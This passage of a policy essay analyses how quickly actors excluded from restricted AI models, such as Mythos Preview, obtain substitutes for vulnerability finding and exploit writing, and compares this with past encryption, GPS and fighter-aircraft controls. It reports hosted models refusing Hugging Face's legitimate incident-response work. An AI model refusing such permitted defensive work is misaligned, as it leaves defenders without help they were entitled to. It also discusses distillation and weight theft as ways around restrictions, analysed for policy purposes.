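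Some of these delays rest on very few reports. Dropping the earliest source at either end could shrink the delay for expert sign-up systems from 8.9 months to 0.2. The delays for open weights are more robust at the capable level, where the estimate for finding vulnerabilities stays between 7.8 and 15.9 months.

Lbath and colleagues call the delays upper bounds, since a model may have been able to do the work months before anyone documented it. They also fitted trends to twelve security benchmarks, on which open models reached closed models' scores about eight months later, with a range of 5.4 to 10 months.

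The map also shows differences in kind between access levels, which the statement that open models are "eight months behind" leaves out. Open-weight systems have found and confirmed vulnerabilities at expert level without human help. Only a partner-level system has done so in code that experts had already examined for years. Outside firms confirmed 90.6% of the 1,752 findings from Mythos Preview that they assessed. Agents have picked their own targets and carried attacks through only inside laboratories.

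### Why the figures differ

Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of task. Kimi K3 was 5 points behind the leaders on the general index but scored less than half as high as they did at developing exploits. The Decoder suggests that Claude's filters may explain the difference. They block requests about advanced attacks, so if Moonshot trained Kimi K3 partly on Claude's answers, as an American official alleged, the training material would have contained little on that subject. Nobody has confirmed this explanation, but it fits the scores. Lags can also be long in subjects unrelated to security. Epoch AI found open models about seven months behind on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

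Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn against measuring every generation of models with one fixed set of benchmarks, since each benchmark suits the period that produced it. An old test becomes so easy that restricted and open models both approach full marks, and the measured gap disappears. A very hard test can make two weak models look equal because both score zero, as Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 did at the last stage of ExploitBench.

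The effort that testers put into a model can matter more than any of the lags above. A common measure of an AI agent's ability is its *time horizon*, the length of task, in a human expert's working time, that it completes half the time. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a summary of other researchers' work, gives GPT-5.3 Codex a time horizon of 3.1 hours on hacking tasks. When the researchers reran its failed tasks with a budget of 10 million tokens, its time horizon rose to 10.5 hours. The summary also reports that time horizons have doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, so the larger budget had about the same effect as ten months of progress. I would treat these numbers as rough because they come from a secondary source. But testers who give closed and open models very different budgets could create or hide a lag of most of a year.

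AISI checked for this problem with a budget of 50 million tokens per task and a larger set of 96 tasks, and the open models still matched the same closed ones. However, it did not tune its setup to get the most out of the open models, and thinks it slightly underestimated them. A determined user with the weights can also retrain the model for a particular job, which no standard test covers.

But all of these lags start when a closed model reaches partners or the public, so they leave out the time its developer had it before then. Epoch AI gives this as one reason its estimate may be too low. Another is that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions their developers could not have seen, perhaps because open-model developers work harder at raising public scores.

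### Why a lag is not a waiting time

These lags separate two models' release dates, whereas the wait in Commey's model lasts until an actor can use its substitute, so the lags can't be put straight into the model. The average wait is the inverse of the substitution rate, so if the waits equaled the lags, four months would mean a rate of 3 a year, eight months 1.5, and fourteen months 0.86.

Most actors reach that point some time after the weights are released. They need hardware or a hosting service, software that lets the model use tools and work through a long job, and someone who can judge the results. Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 on 27 January 2026. The first documented case of an open-weight model finding real vulnerabilities unaided, with most of its findings correct, came from an agent built on Kimi K2.5. Lbath and colleagues date it to April. The first known success therefore came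 two to three months after the release, and whoever achieved it was presumably among the quickest.

Use of these models also seems to spread slowly after the first success. In the public vulnerability records that Lbath and colleagues examined, only a few dozen organisations each quarter credit an AI system with a discovery, though the true number is higher because most records don't name a tool. The typical time between the publication of a vulnerability and a confirmed attack has not shortened since 2022. Attackers may not be using these models on a large scale yet, or may be using them in ways that don't show up in the records.

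Compute is unlikely to hold back most resource-constrained actors. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 produced working exploits for Firefox after Mozilla had published fixes but before they reached users, for about $1,000 of computing each. A criminal group or a small hospital could afford that, but the hospital would still need someone who knew what to do with the output.

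An actor may also obtain a substitute before the open release. An intelligence service that steals a closed model two months after its launch has waited two months, regardless of when the next open model comes out. The lag measures only the open-release route to a substitute, while the substitution rate includes every route.

Even if everybody used the same route, we could not tell from a single lag which group would gain. Suppose an open model arrives after four months, and a security agency then needs one month to put it to work while a hospital needs fourteen. Their waits are five and eighteen months, which correspond to average rates of 2.4 and 0.67 a year. If an outside firm ran the model for the hospital, so that it also needed only one month, both rates would be 2.4 and the moat between them would disappear, even though the release-date lag would still be four months.

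The measurements help us judge Commey's illustrative rates. A rate of 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries implies an average wait of 12.6 months. In cybersecurity, open models have mostly matched closed ones within four to eight months, so the rate implies that these adversaries take another five to nine months to put an open model to use. That seems slow for an organisation with its own engineers, so 0.95 may well be too low for this task. The 0.70 for defenders is much harder to check, because their wait depends mainly on what happens after the weights are released.

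## How excluded actors find substitutes

An actor without access to a restricted model can wait for somebody to publish open weights, build its own model, use a rival's, train one on the restricted model's answers, steal the weights or get them after a leak, or buy access from somebody who has it. Commey combines all of these into a single substitution rate. An actor can also put a weaker model inside better software. Tests during 2026 drew attention to this route, which matters a great deal in software security.

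Public evidence covers some of these routes better than others. Developers announce their releases, and security companies publish tests of weaker models partly because the results help sell their products. Thieves and resellers publish nothing, so the few documented thefts are weak evidence of how often theft happens.

### Building a model or using a rival's

Few actors can build a frontier model, but Z.ai has built one that is close to the frontier in hacking. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company improved GLM-5.3 by letting it practise cyber tasks in controlled environments. In Z.ai's own tests, only Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol then beat it at writing browser exploits. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* adds that the model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of triggering known vulnerabilities, against 83.8% for Mythos 5. Epoch AI's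 *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) had already judged CyberGym close to its ceiling, so that lead means little. SC Media reports that Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within six to twelve months, but Z.ai took only about four to get there on exploits.

Actors without access to Mythos Preview depend on what other developers release. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI launched soon after Mythos Preview, was a partial substitute. On hacking benchmarks, most of which test exploit writing, GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead of the trend, while the version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic's partners received was about seven months ahead. Some people concluded that the two models were equally good at hacking, which Epoch AI attributed partly to scores from an early version of Mythos Preview.

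A foreign release can also be a weaker substitute than its developer claims. Z.ai ranked GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 for coding. CAISI found that it performed well below the older Opus 4.6 on CAISI's own software-engineering test, and rated its overall abilities level with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier.

Actors who rely on Chinese open weights depend on Chinese companies continuing to release them. Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights because of the cybersecurity risk and gave selected security partners access first, much as Anthropic had done with Mythos Preview.

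### Copying, theft and resale

Distillation, or training a model on another model's answers, saves the copier much of the work of discovering good answers. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that in June 2026, researchers at the security firm Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2 might be an illegal distillation of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. The article says that Z.ai did not respond to a request for comment. The allegation remains unproven, as does a similar one about Kimi K3.

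Filters can keep a hosted model's answers about exploits out of the training data for a distilled copy, as may have happened with Kimi K3. The copy's developer then has to teach it that skill another way, possibly with practice environments like Z.ai's. Distillation may therefore work best as a head start for independent development.

Theft and leaks of model weights benefit different actors. A state that steals a model's weights will probably keep them to itself, which gives one adversary a substitute and defenders nothing. A public leak, like that of Meta's LLaMA in 2023, reaches everyone with suitable hardware at about the same time. Commey identifies both routes but doesn't estimate how often either occurs. Developers can reduce the risk by giving fewer people access to the weights. After the July break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the internal prototype involved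 and restricted researchers' access to it, according to Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026).

Intermediaries sell or lend the use of their access to others. There is little public evidence of the illicit trade, but lawful examples are easy to find. Semgrep, a company that sells code-scanning software, has access to Mythos through Project Glasswing and to OpenAI's restricted models through a similar programme. SC Media cites a Reuters report that the US cybersecurity agency CISA had begun scanning government systems with Mythos. An office whose systems CISA scans gets the findings without needing an account, hardware or the skill to run the model. This may be the fastest route for a small defender, if someone with access chooses to scan its systems.

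### Weaker models in better software

Security companies call the software around a model a *harness* or *scaffold*. It selects which code the model sees, runs programs for it, checks its answers and prompts it to try again.

A better harness can make up for a weaker model. *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (2026) put the same model into two agent programs and compared them on 70 matched attempts to write exploits for operating systems. One program succeeded 31 times and the other 20, although the order reversed slightly on one set of Windows tasks. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here's how they compare to Mythos* (2026) found a larger effect in detection. GPT-5.6 Sol found 6.5 times as many known vulnerabilities in the best of three harnesses as in the worst. (Semgrep sells one of the three.)

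Three companies tested whether weaker models in a good harness could have found the flaws that made Mythos Preview famous. They used flaws that Anthropic had described publicly. All three sell code-security tools, so each had a commercial interest in the result.

Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* reports AISLE's tests of eight small, cheap or open models. Each model received the function that contained the flaw, with some context. The first flaw, in the operating system FreeBSD, was 17 years old and let an outsider take control of a machine over the network. The second, a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, was much subtler and depended on very large numbers wrapping around.

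Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* used GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which anyone could sign up for. The model divided a file into chunks, and a separate agent examined each chunk and could also read the rest of the code. Scanning a file cost less than $30.

Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) objected that recognising a flaw in a function you are given is far easier than finding it. Semgrep ran three closed and two open models eight times each, first on the whole file and then on the function alone.

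| Test | What the model received | FreeBSD flaw | OpenBSD flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fort | The function, often with hints | All 8 models found it | 1 of 8 models explained it fully |
| Vidoc Security | One file, which the model divided into chunks | Both models, 3 runs out of 3 | Opus 4.6 in 3 of 3 runs, GPT-5.4 in none |
| Semgrep | One whole file | No complete answer in 40 runs | No complete answer in 40 runs |
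| Semgrep | The function alone | All 3 closed models identified it in every run | Full explanation in at most 4 of 40 runs |

Opus 4.6 missed the OpenBSD flaw in all eight of Semgrep's whole-file runs but found it in all three of Vidoc's runs. Vidoc split the code into chunks, so the model examined one small piece at a time. This probably explains much of the difference, though the prompts and grading also differed. Fort answers the objection by arguing that a good harness narrows the search before the model has to spot anything, and these results support that argument.

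But even Vidoc began with a file it knew contained a flaw, and it got only partial results on two other Mythos findings, in the video software FFmpeg and the encryption library wolfSSL. In real use, nobody knows which of thousands of files to open, or whether any of them contains a flaw. *VulnGym* (2026) tested this harder search by giving three open-weight models a whole code repository. On the measure where they did best, the models found between 6% and 23% of the flaws in the hard cases. The most successful harness for one model was the least successful for another.

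False alarms are the other difficulty. After a reader's challenge, AISLE gave its models the repaired FreeBSD function. Only one of them correctly called it safe in all three runs, and most invented reasons why it was still vulnerable. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, ten of them flawed. A model that catches all ten but wrongly flags 5% of the others will report about 500 problems that don't exist. A hospital with one IT employee can't build the software that a company with a security team could use to filter those out.

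Some results are more encouraging for people with little money. *Code-Augur* (2026) describes a purpose-built harness that used the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro to rediscover a wolfSSL flaw first reported by Mythos. The run took two and a quarter hours and cost $1.39. The security firm SRLabs ran a small open model on a Mac laptop and got about as many findings on two applications as it did from much larger cloud models, though those findings may not be as accurate.

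*Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) tested twelve set-ups on a single consumer graphics card. It concluded that the choice of set-up mattered mainly because it affected the number of attempts allowed and the quality of the loop around the model. Repeated attempts can compensate for much of a model's weakness. A model that succeeds one time in ten has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent tries, and a 90% chance in 22 tries. This helps only if there is a way to identify the success, such as a visible program crash. Without one, more attempts also produce more false alarms.

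### Finding a flaw and exploiting it

In software security, whether a substitute is adequate depends heavily on whether the actor wants to find flaws or to exploit them.

Semgrep's *We have Mythos at Home* (2026) tested how well models detect a common web flaw that lets a user read someone else's records by changing an ID number. It scored them by F1, which is high only if a model finds most of the real flaws and raises few false alarms. With a simple harness and a prompt, GLM-5.2 scored 39%. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, scored 28% or 37%, depending on which Claude model it ran. GLM-5.2 cost about $0.17 per flaw found. Semgrep warned that this was one task, one dataset and one run.

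Drew Dennison, the company's technology chief, distinguished this result from exploit writing. Dennison told SC Media that Mythos's real strength was turning a hunch into a working exploit at scale, and that "Nothing open-weight is close to that." Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* reports that Mythos Preview turned a set of Firefox vulnerabilities into 181 usable attacks, while Anthropic's previous flagship managed two. Epoch AI could not tell how much of an advance Mythos Preview was in detection. In May, the number of serious flaws recorded by 21 major organisations rose to well over three times its 2025 level, but Anthropic had provided up to $100 million of credits to pay for the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws on that budget. When Mythos Preview examined curl, a widely used program whose maintainers had already tried several AI scanners,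 it found one minor flaw.

Dennison's statement soon stopped being true, because GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits by August. On Semgrep's detection task, however, GLM-5.3 found 11.7% of the real flaws, while its predecessor, GLM-5.2, found 16.0% and Kimi K3 found 24.4%. Mythos found 13.9%, but the comparison is rough because Mythos ran only inside Anthropic's own scanning product, which looks for many kinds of flaw at once, and Semgrep graded it by a different method. Someone who wanted to find only this kind of flaw would have gained little from access to Mythos, and the open models were at least adequate substitutes.

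An actor's substitution rate therefore differs by task, which makes the case for restriction stronger than the overall lag suggests. Defenders mostly need to find and fix flaws, and substitutes for that are plentiful, while attackers also need exploits, for which substitutes arrived later. But skill at writing exploits also helps defenders. Epoch AI attributes Mythos Preview's low rate of false alarms partly to this skill, because a working exploit proves that a flaw is real. Defenders who lack it have to sort the findings by hand.

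### When hosted models refused the defenders

A capable model can also be inadequate because it refuses to do the work. Hugging Face's response team had this problem after a break-in that ran from 9 to 13 July 2026. The company's AI-assisted monitoring detected the attack, and the team then had to reconstruct the timeline from the attacker's log, work out which credentials the attacker had touched, and separate real damage from decoys.

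Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) did not name the hosted models whose filters blocked this work. Forlini later identified them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused a large part of it. The team ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished in hours what would usually have taken days. Running the model locally also kept the attacker's data, and the credentials in it, inside the company.

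GLM-5.2 was months behind the frontier on hacking tests, but it was more useful here because it would read the log and the stronger hosted models refused to. In Commey's model, the filters had pushed the hosted models' usefulness for this task close to zero. Hugging Face could switch quickly because it had the hardware and the engineers, and because Z.ai had published the weights on 16 June, about three weeks before the attack. A hospital would have met the same refusals and had no other model to switch to.

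Hugging Face did not take this as an argument against safeguards on hosted models. It advised defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready on their own machines before an incident.

We cannot tell from one incident how often hosted models refuse legitimate security work, or how soon a provider would have made an exception for a responder it had identified. We also don't know how much GLM-5.2 contributed compared with the team's own skill. Commey suggests matched trials in which hosted and self-hosted models analyse the same incident, but these would cover only the defenders' side. The filters may have stopped many attackers in the same week, and we cannot count them from one defender's account.

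### How the routes add up

Suppose that an actor pursues several routes at once, with rates λ1, λ2 and so on, and that success on one has no bearing on the others. The chance of having got nothing from the first route by time t is exp(−λ1·t). An actor with no substitute at all has failed on every route, so we multiply the chances, which adds the exponents:

exp(−λ1·t) × exp(−λ2·t) × … = exp(−(λ1 + λ2 + …)·t)

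This is the same curve as for a single route whose rate is the sum of all the others:

λ = λ1 + λ2 + …

Closing one route therefore has a limited effect. Commey's illustrative rate for sophisticated adversaries is 0.95 per year. If better security at the laboratories closed a theft route that contributes 0.20 of this, the total would fall to 0.75, and the average wait would rise from 1/0.95 = 1.05 years to 1/0.75 = 1.33 years, a delay of about 3.4 months. The chance that an adversary has a substitute within a year would fall from 61% to 53%. To double the average wait, the laboratories would have to close routes that make up half the total rate.

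Closing a route that contributes x to an actor's annual rate λ delays that actor by x/[λ(λ − x)] years on average, so the same loss delays a slower actor more. If defenders, whose rate is 0.70, also lose a route that contributes 0.20, their average wait rises from 1.43 to 2 years, a delay of almost seven months. Better protection against theft does not delay honest defenders, since they were not going to steal the model. Stopping a foreign open release would close a route for both sides, and if the route contributed equally to each side's rate, defenders would lose twice as much time as the other side.

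In practice, the routes to a substitute partly depend on one another. If a foreign laboratory trains its open models partly on a hosted model's answers, preventing distillation closes one route and also slows another, the release of those open models.

An actor needs only one route to work, but it needs every step within that route. One that relies on open weights may need both the hardware and someone who can run the model, so it can't start until it has both. If each arrives at a constant rate and takes a year on average, getting both takes an average of a year and a half. With two alternative routes that each take a year on average, the first would be available after an average of six months. For a small hospital, a missing step can matter more than the number of routes that exist in principle.

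### What an actor will pay for speed

So far the rates have been fixed, but an actor that wants a substitute badly can spend more on getting one. Commey's effort model lets each actor choose. Its rate is a background rate, λ0, plus whatever its effort e adds:

λ = λ0 + k·e

The background rate covers substitutes that appear without any effort by the actor, and k measures how productive the actor's effort is. Effort e costs c·e²/2, so each further unit costs more than the last. The actor gains v for every discounted year it has the capability.

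More speed is always worth something, but it is worth less to an actor that is already fast, because there is less waiting left to cut. The actor keeps adding effort until the next unit would cost as much as it brings in:

c·e = v·k / (λ0 + k·e + ρ)²

The left side is the marginal cost and the right side is the marginal value, where ρ is the discount rate. As effort increases, the marginal cost rises from zero and the marginal value falls, so the two are equal at exactly one level of effort.

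We can choose numbers that reproduce Commey's two rates. We give both sides a background rate of 0.45, set k and c to 1, and set the discount rate to 0.35. An adversary that values a year of access at 0.845 then chooses an effort of 0.50, for a rate of 0.95. A defender that values it at 0.276 chooses 0.25, for a rate of 0.70. The adversary's rate is only about a third higher than the defender's, even though it values access three times as much.

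Restriction also leads actors to increase their effort. If both sides lose 0.20 of their background rate, the adversary raises its effort from 0.50 to 0.59, and its average wait lengthens by about 1.6 months instead of the three and a half it would without the extra effort. The defender also raises its effort but still waits almost four months longer than before. The exact figures depend on the chosen inputs, but some recovery occurs regardless, because a slower actor always has more to gain from speeding up.

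In the model, adversaries could find substitutes faster than defenders because they may value the capability more, have cheaper ways of getting it, or have fewer scruples about theft. Many defenders also capture only part of the benefit of their work. A volunteer who fixes a flaw in a shared library protects thousands of organisations that paid nothing, so the volunteer has much less reason to pay for a substitute than society as a whole does.

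Defenders can also be faster, because they can buy tools openly, share them and accept subsidies. AISLE says it has been finding flaws in live software since mid-2025, well before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and that it found all twelve flaws fixed in a single release of the encryption library OpenSSL. A criminal group may have a stronger motive but still be slower if it has to hide its purchases and can't hire openly.

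Commey treats each side's choice separately. But attackers may learn from defenders' published methods, and both sides compete for some of the same skilled people and hardware.

### Measuring risk against the substitutes

In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues argued, in Commey's summary, that the risk of an open model should be measured against its substitutes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes this *marginal risk* as the risk to society that a release adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. Kapoor and colleagues also argued that open models bring both benefits and harms because users can adapt them and nobody can easily monitor their use.

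If a free model already finds a certain kind of flaw as well as a restricted one does, releasing the restricted model adds little risk from that kind of flaw. The added risk also depends on the actor, so it should be assessed for each type of actor rather than averaged across them. An intelligence service that has stolen an equivalent model gains almost nothing from a release, while an opportunistic attacker with no substitute gets nearly the full benefit of the model.

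Marginal risk can also mislead when developers apply it to one release after another. If each new open model makes attackers 5% more capable than the last, every release looks harmless beside its predecessor, yet ten releases make attackers 63% more capable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns of this accumulation. Also comparing each model with what was available at a fixed earlier date would reveal it.

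Most current evaluations still do not systematically compare open models with existing tools and closed models, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026). *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists the extra risk from open weights as an unresolved question. A comparison made at release can also go out of date because users may later retrain the model and weaken its safeguards, so the *Framework* proposes predefined triggers for evaluating it again.

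## Earlier restrictions on encryption, satellite navigation and fighter aircraft

Export-control officials compared restricted technologies with their substitutes long before anyone restricted an AI model. In a test called *foreign availability*, they check whether a buyer abroad could get a comparable item from a source outside the country imposing the control. If so, the control reduces domestic firms' sales and denies the buyer little.

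Enough time has passed to compare three older cases: American export limits on encryption, the deliberate degradation of civilian GPS, and attempts to copy advanced fighter aircraft.

### Encryption

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. An eavesdropper can try every possible key, but each extra bit of key length doubles the number of keys to try. A computer that could try every 40-bit key in an hour would need seven and a half years to try every 56-bit key. For 112-bit keys, it would need far longer than the universe has existed.

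Before 1996, the US government classed encryption products with keys longer than 40 bits as munitions, according to the Federalist Society's *Encryption Technology*. Late that year, President Clinton moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Department, which began to allow exports of up to 56 bits. For the first two years, exporters had to commit to developing "key recovery", which would let police with legal authority read the encrypted data. *Encryption*, a report on the 1998 controls by the Bureau of Export Administration, which ran them, explains that terrorists and drug smugglers could use encryption to hide their communications. Americans could use any encryption they liked at home, so the privileged actors were buyers in the United States and the constrained ones were buyers abroad.

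By the end of the decade, buyers abroad had plenty of alternatives. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) identified 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, up from 656 products and 29 countries in December 1997. At least 167 of the 805, about a fifth, used strong methods, most often Triple DES, which has an effective key length of 112 or 168 bits. The team searched the web, trade magazines and mailing lists, so it may well have missed some products. The count also does not measure how many people used them.

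Some foreign firms profited from the restriction. Brokat, a German company founded in 1994, sold online-banking software with stronger encryption than German banks could get in American browsers. By 1998 it had half of the European internet-banking market, according to a presidential advisory committee that Hoffman and colleagues quote. Baltimore Technologies, an Irish and British firm, sold a program that sent traffic from the weakened American browsers through its own 128-bit encryption software, so banks could keep using those browsers.

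People disagreed about how good the substitutes were. Hoffman and colleagues rated foreign and American products as comparable on average, after buying or downloading some of the foreign ones. The Bureau of Export Administration thought American encryption was superior overall but added that few customers checked quality before buying. Neither was neutral, since Americans for Computer Privacy, a group that lobbied officials on encryption policy, paid for part of Hoffman's survey, and the Bureau was defending its own controls.

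This disagreement matters for foreign availability because the Bureau thought the test had to consider the quality of foreign encryption and whether other governments also restricted its export. A programming mistake can expose data whatever the key length, so some of the 167 nominally strong products might not have been secure in practice.

But the test could not have forced the government to act. Clinton's 1996 order, reprinted in the Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001), exempted encryption from the foreign-availability provisions of export law. Clinton had determined that exports could harm national security even where comparable foreign products existed, and that the relevant facts were too sensitive for courts or the public to examine. The Commerce Secretary could still consider foreign availability but did not have to. A 1999 Senate bill would have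 freed strong products for export whenever foreign products matched their strength, but it did not advance beyond committee approval, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*.

The government relaxed the rules anyway. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) let companies export encryption products with keys of any length to non-government buyers almost anywhere, usually after a technical review. Companies could also export retail products to foreign governments, and people could post open-source encryption code online if they notified the Bureau. Exports to seven countries that the United States listed as supporting terrorism remained banned.

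*Administration Announces New Approach to Encryption* (White House, 1999) cited growing worldwide demand for strong encryption and the needs of electronic commerce as reasons for the change. The Bureau of Export Administration later added that it wanted American industry to keep its technological lead. It did not concede that the controls had failed, arguing that they could still be very effective because a core group of companies supplied much of the world's encryption.

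That argument has some merit. Most people use whatever encryption comes with their software. As long as American browsers were popular abroad, the export limits probably kept many ordinary users on weak keys, including any criminals who didn't think about encryption. A bank or a careful smuggler could get stronger encryption elsewhere. The restriction therefore worked best on people who had little reason to look for a substitute, and presumably few of them were terrorists or smugglers.

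### Satellite navigation

A GPS receiver calculates its distance to at least four satellites from how long their signals take to arrive, then uses those distances to work out its position. From 1990, the US military deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate under a policy called Selective Availability. It added a small, varying error to the satellites' clocks and had the satellites broadcast incorrect orbit data. Light travels 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, so a clock error of 200 nanoseconds makes a satellite seem 60 metres nearer or farther than it is. Military receivers had keys that let them remove the errors.

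The National Research Council's *The Global Positioning System* (1995) gives an accuracy of 100 metres for civilian receivers and 21 metres for military ones, meaning that about 95% of readings fall within that distance of the true position. The gap was therefore 79 metres, and the military receiver was almost five times as accurate.

Civilians could remove most of the added error without breaking the military's keys. Somebody puts a receiver at a point whose exact position is known from a survey. This reference station knows how far away each satellite really is, so it can compare the true distance with the one its receiver measures:

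station's measured distance − station's true distance = shared error + station's own error

The station broadcasts this difference by radio. A ship nearby is picking up the same false signal, so its measurement contains the same shared error. When it subtracts the broadcast correction, the shared error cancels:

corrected distance = ship's true distance + ship's own error − station's own error

Suppose Selective Availability adds 60 metres to the apparent distance of one satellite. The station measures this error and broadcasts it, and the ship subtracts it from its own measurement. Only a few metres of error remain, mostly from the two receivers and from differences in the atmosphere above them. The station has to keep sending new corrections because the added error keeps changing. The remaining error also grows by about a metre for every 150 kilometres between the ship and the station.

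By March 1999, the US Coast Guard was running a full network of stations along the American coasts, the Great Lakes and major rivers that broadcast corrections for errors another part of the US government had deliberately added to the GPS signal. The Coast Guard promised an accuracy of better than 10 metres and often did better.

| Civilian signal | Civilian error | Military error | Military lead |
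|---|---|---|---|
| Degraded | 100 m | 21 m | 79 m |
| Degraded, with Coast Guard corrections | Under 10 m | 21 m | None (civilians ahead by over 11 m) |
| After Selective Availability ended | 10–20 m | 21 m | About none |

The military figure is a specification, and real military receivers may have done better. A military user could also use corrections, so the civilian lead in the second row exists only over a military receiver working without them. After the policy ended, civilian receivers should in theory have matched military ones, according to the government's page *Selective Availability*. (The Department of Defense (2001) guaranteed civilians only 36 metres, which was a cautious minimum rather than the usual result.)

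Officials said the government ended its GPS restriction in May 2000 because the military could now deny GPS to an enemy in a particular region, rather than because ground stations had defeated the restriction. In the White House's *Press Briefing by Neal Lane* (2000), Arthur Money, an assistant secretary of defense, said that the only thing holding up the decision was whether the military could do this. A test early that year convinced the Pentagon that it could. Money would not explain how regional denial worked, but said that if the military used it in the Balkans, somebody in Berlin or Athens would not have a problem.

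In the White House's *Statement by the President Regarding the United States' Decision to Stop Degrading* (2000), Clinton also said that better accuracy would help transport safety, science and business, and that threat assessments had concluded the change would have minimal impact on national security. The statement does not explain why the impact would be so small. One reason may have been that anyone able to set up a station could already use correction signals to get around the degradation.

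The restriction was also expensive for people it was not meant to affect. GPS had more than four million users by then, according to the White House's *Improving the Civilian Global Positioning System (GPS)* (2000). The Department of Transportation was spending $100 million to $120 million that year on correction systems. It would have needed some of them anyway, because aircraft and ships in tight spaces need greater accuracy than even the undegraded signal provides, and a prompt warning if a satellite fails.

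Regional denial preserved a military advantage by letting the military block the signal where it was fighting, instead of degrading it for everyone in the world all the time. In 2007 the government decided to buy its next generation of satellites without the ability to degrade the signal, so a later president could not simply switch Selective Availability back on.

### Fighter aircraft

Stealth fighters are the best evidence that a capability gap can last. *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2018) compares China's efforts to imitate American stealth fighters with Imperial Germany's response to HMS *Dreadnought*, the British battleship that made earlier ones obsolete. Germany built a comparable ship, but China had much more trouble with fighters, despite modern communications, foreign trade and espionage.

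Gilli and Gilli attribute the difference to an enormous increase in the complexity of weapons. A simple calculation shows why complexity might matter. If a copied machine has 100 essential parts and the copier gets each one right 99% of the time, the copier will get all of them right in 37% of attempts. With 1,000 parts, this falls to about one attempt in 23,000. Real engineers don't have to get everything right at once, because they can find and fix mistakes, but doing so is much of what makes development slow and expensive.

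The tolerance for error is also very low. In The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019), Gilli and Gilli point out that even a 0.1% chance of engine failure is unacceptable in a single-engine fighter. If that were the chance per flight, an air force flying 100 missions a day would have an engine fail about every ten days. They argue that China lagged in engines and aerospace software as well as in stealth, and that engine trouble had already affected the J-15, an older Chinese fighter.

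Stolen plans are of limited help because part of the necessary knowledge is *tacit*, meaning that people learn it by doing the work and cannot fully write it down. An engineer may know from experience which small change in a manufacturing process will ruin an engine part. In War on the Rocks, Gilli and Gilli quote the former defense secretary Ashton Carter and co-authors, who wrote that "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen." A spy who copies every file still needs people who can use them and an industry that can make the materials and parts.

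One reply is that fighters are unusually hard to master. The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) accepts that the argument holds for weapons that depend on a very broad industrial base, but notes that many militarily important technologies, such as cruise missiles, are considerably easier to master. A country that cannot match the best fighters might therefore still be able to threaten their airfields.

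Other critics think imitation has worked better than Gilli and Gilli allow. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Factors influencing the advancement of China's military technology* attributes China's better weapons mainly to improved manufacturing and to foreign technology, some of it obtained by espionage. MITRE's *Arming the Eagle, Outpacing the Dragon* (2022) credits most of the Chinese military's current capabilities to a strategy of absorbing technology from elsewhere. It also cites a 2021 Pentagon assessment that China was at or near the frontier in many advanced technologies. CNAS, an American defence think tank, warned in 2019 that China might match American military technology, which the Soviet Union never did.

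These replies weaken the general claim that imitation fails, but they are less effective against the narrower claim that it fails for the most complex weapons. Imitation can make a follower much stronger without giving it a fighter equal to the best existing one, and MITRE itself lists the difficulty of copying advanced technology as a limit on China's strategy. All of these judgements are at least four years old, so a lead that existed in 2019 may since have disappeared.

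### Why two gaps closed and one lasted

| | Cost of copying | Independent routes | Skills and industry needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong encryption | Almost nothing once someone has written the software | Makers in dozens of countries, and published code | Good programmers |
| Accurate GPS | A receiver at a surveyed point and a radio link | Government, commercial and private stations | Surveying and ordinary electronics |
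| Stealth fighters | A long and expensive development programme | Few, and all need an advanced aircraft industry | Experienced engineers and a broad industrial base |

Closing any one route would have done little to help the encryption controls, because the rates of separate routes add up. A stricter German export policy would have hurt Brokat's foreign customers, but they could then have bought from Israel or Finland. Fighters have fewer separate routes than it seems. Espionage, reverse engineering and foreign partnerships can all provide information, but they mostly speed up the same route, because the copier must still turn that information into a working aircraft.

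Copying GPS would have been very expensive because it meant launching a set of satellites. Civilians only had to remove an error from a signal they were already receiving, which cost far less. The cost of the cheapest substitute for a particular task is therefore a better guide to how long a restriction will last than the cost of the original technology.

The fighter case is also weaker evidence for restriction than it seems. In the other two cases, the government created the gap by withholding something it could easily have shared. The United States keeps its fighter designs secret, but if Gilli and Gilli are right, much of the gap would remain even if it published them. We can't tell how much the secrecy adds, because nobody has tested who could build a modern stealth fighter from a complete set of published plans.

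AI combines both kinds of technology. Model weights are as easy to copy as encryption software, but making the advanced chips that run them requires specialised factories and years of experience.

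## Whether restricting AI models and chips has kept the gap open

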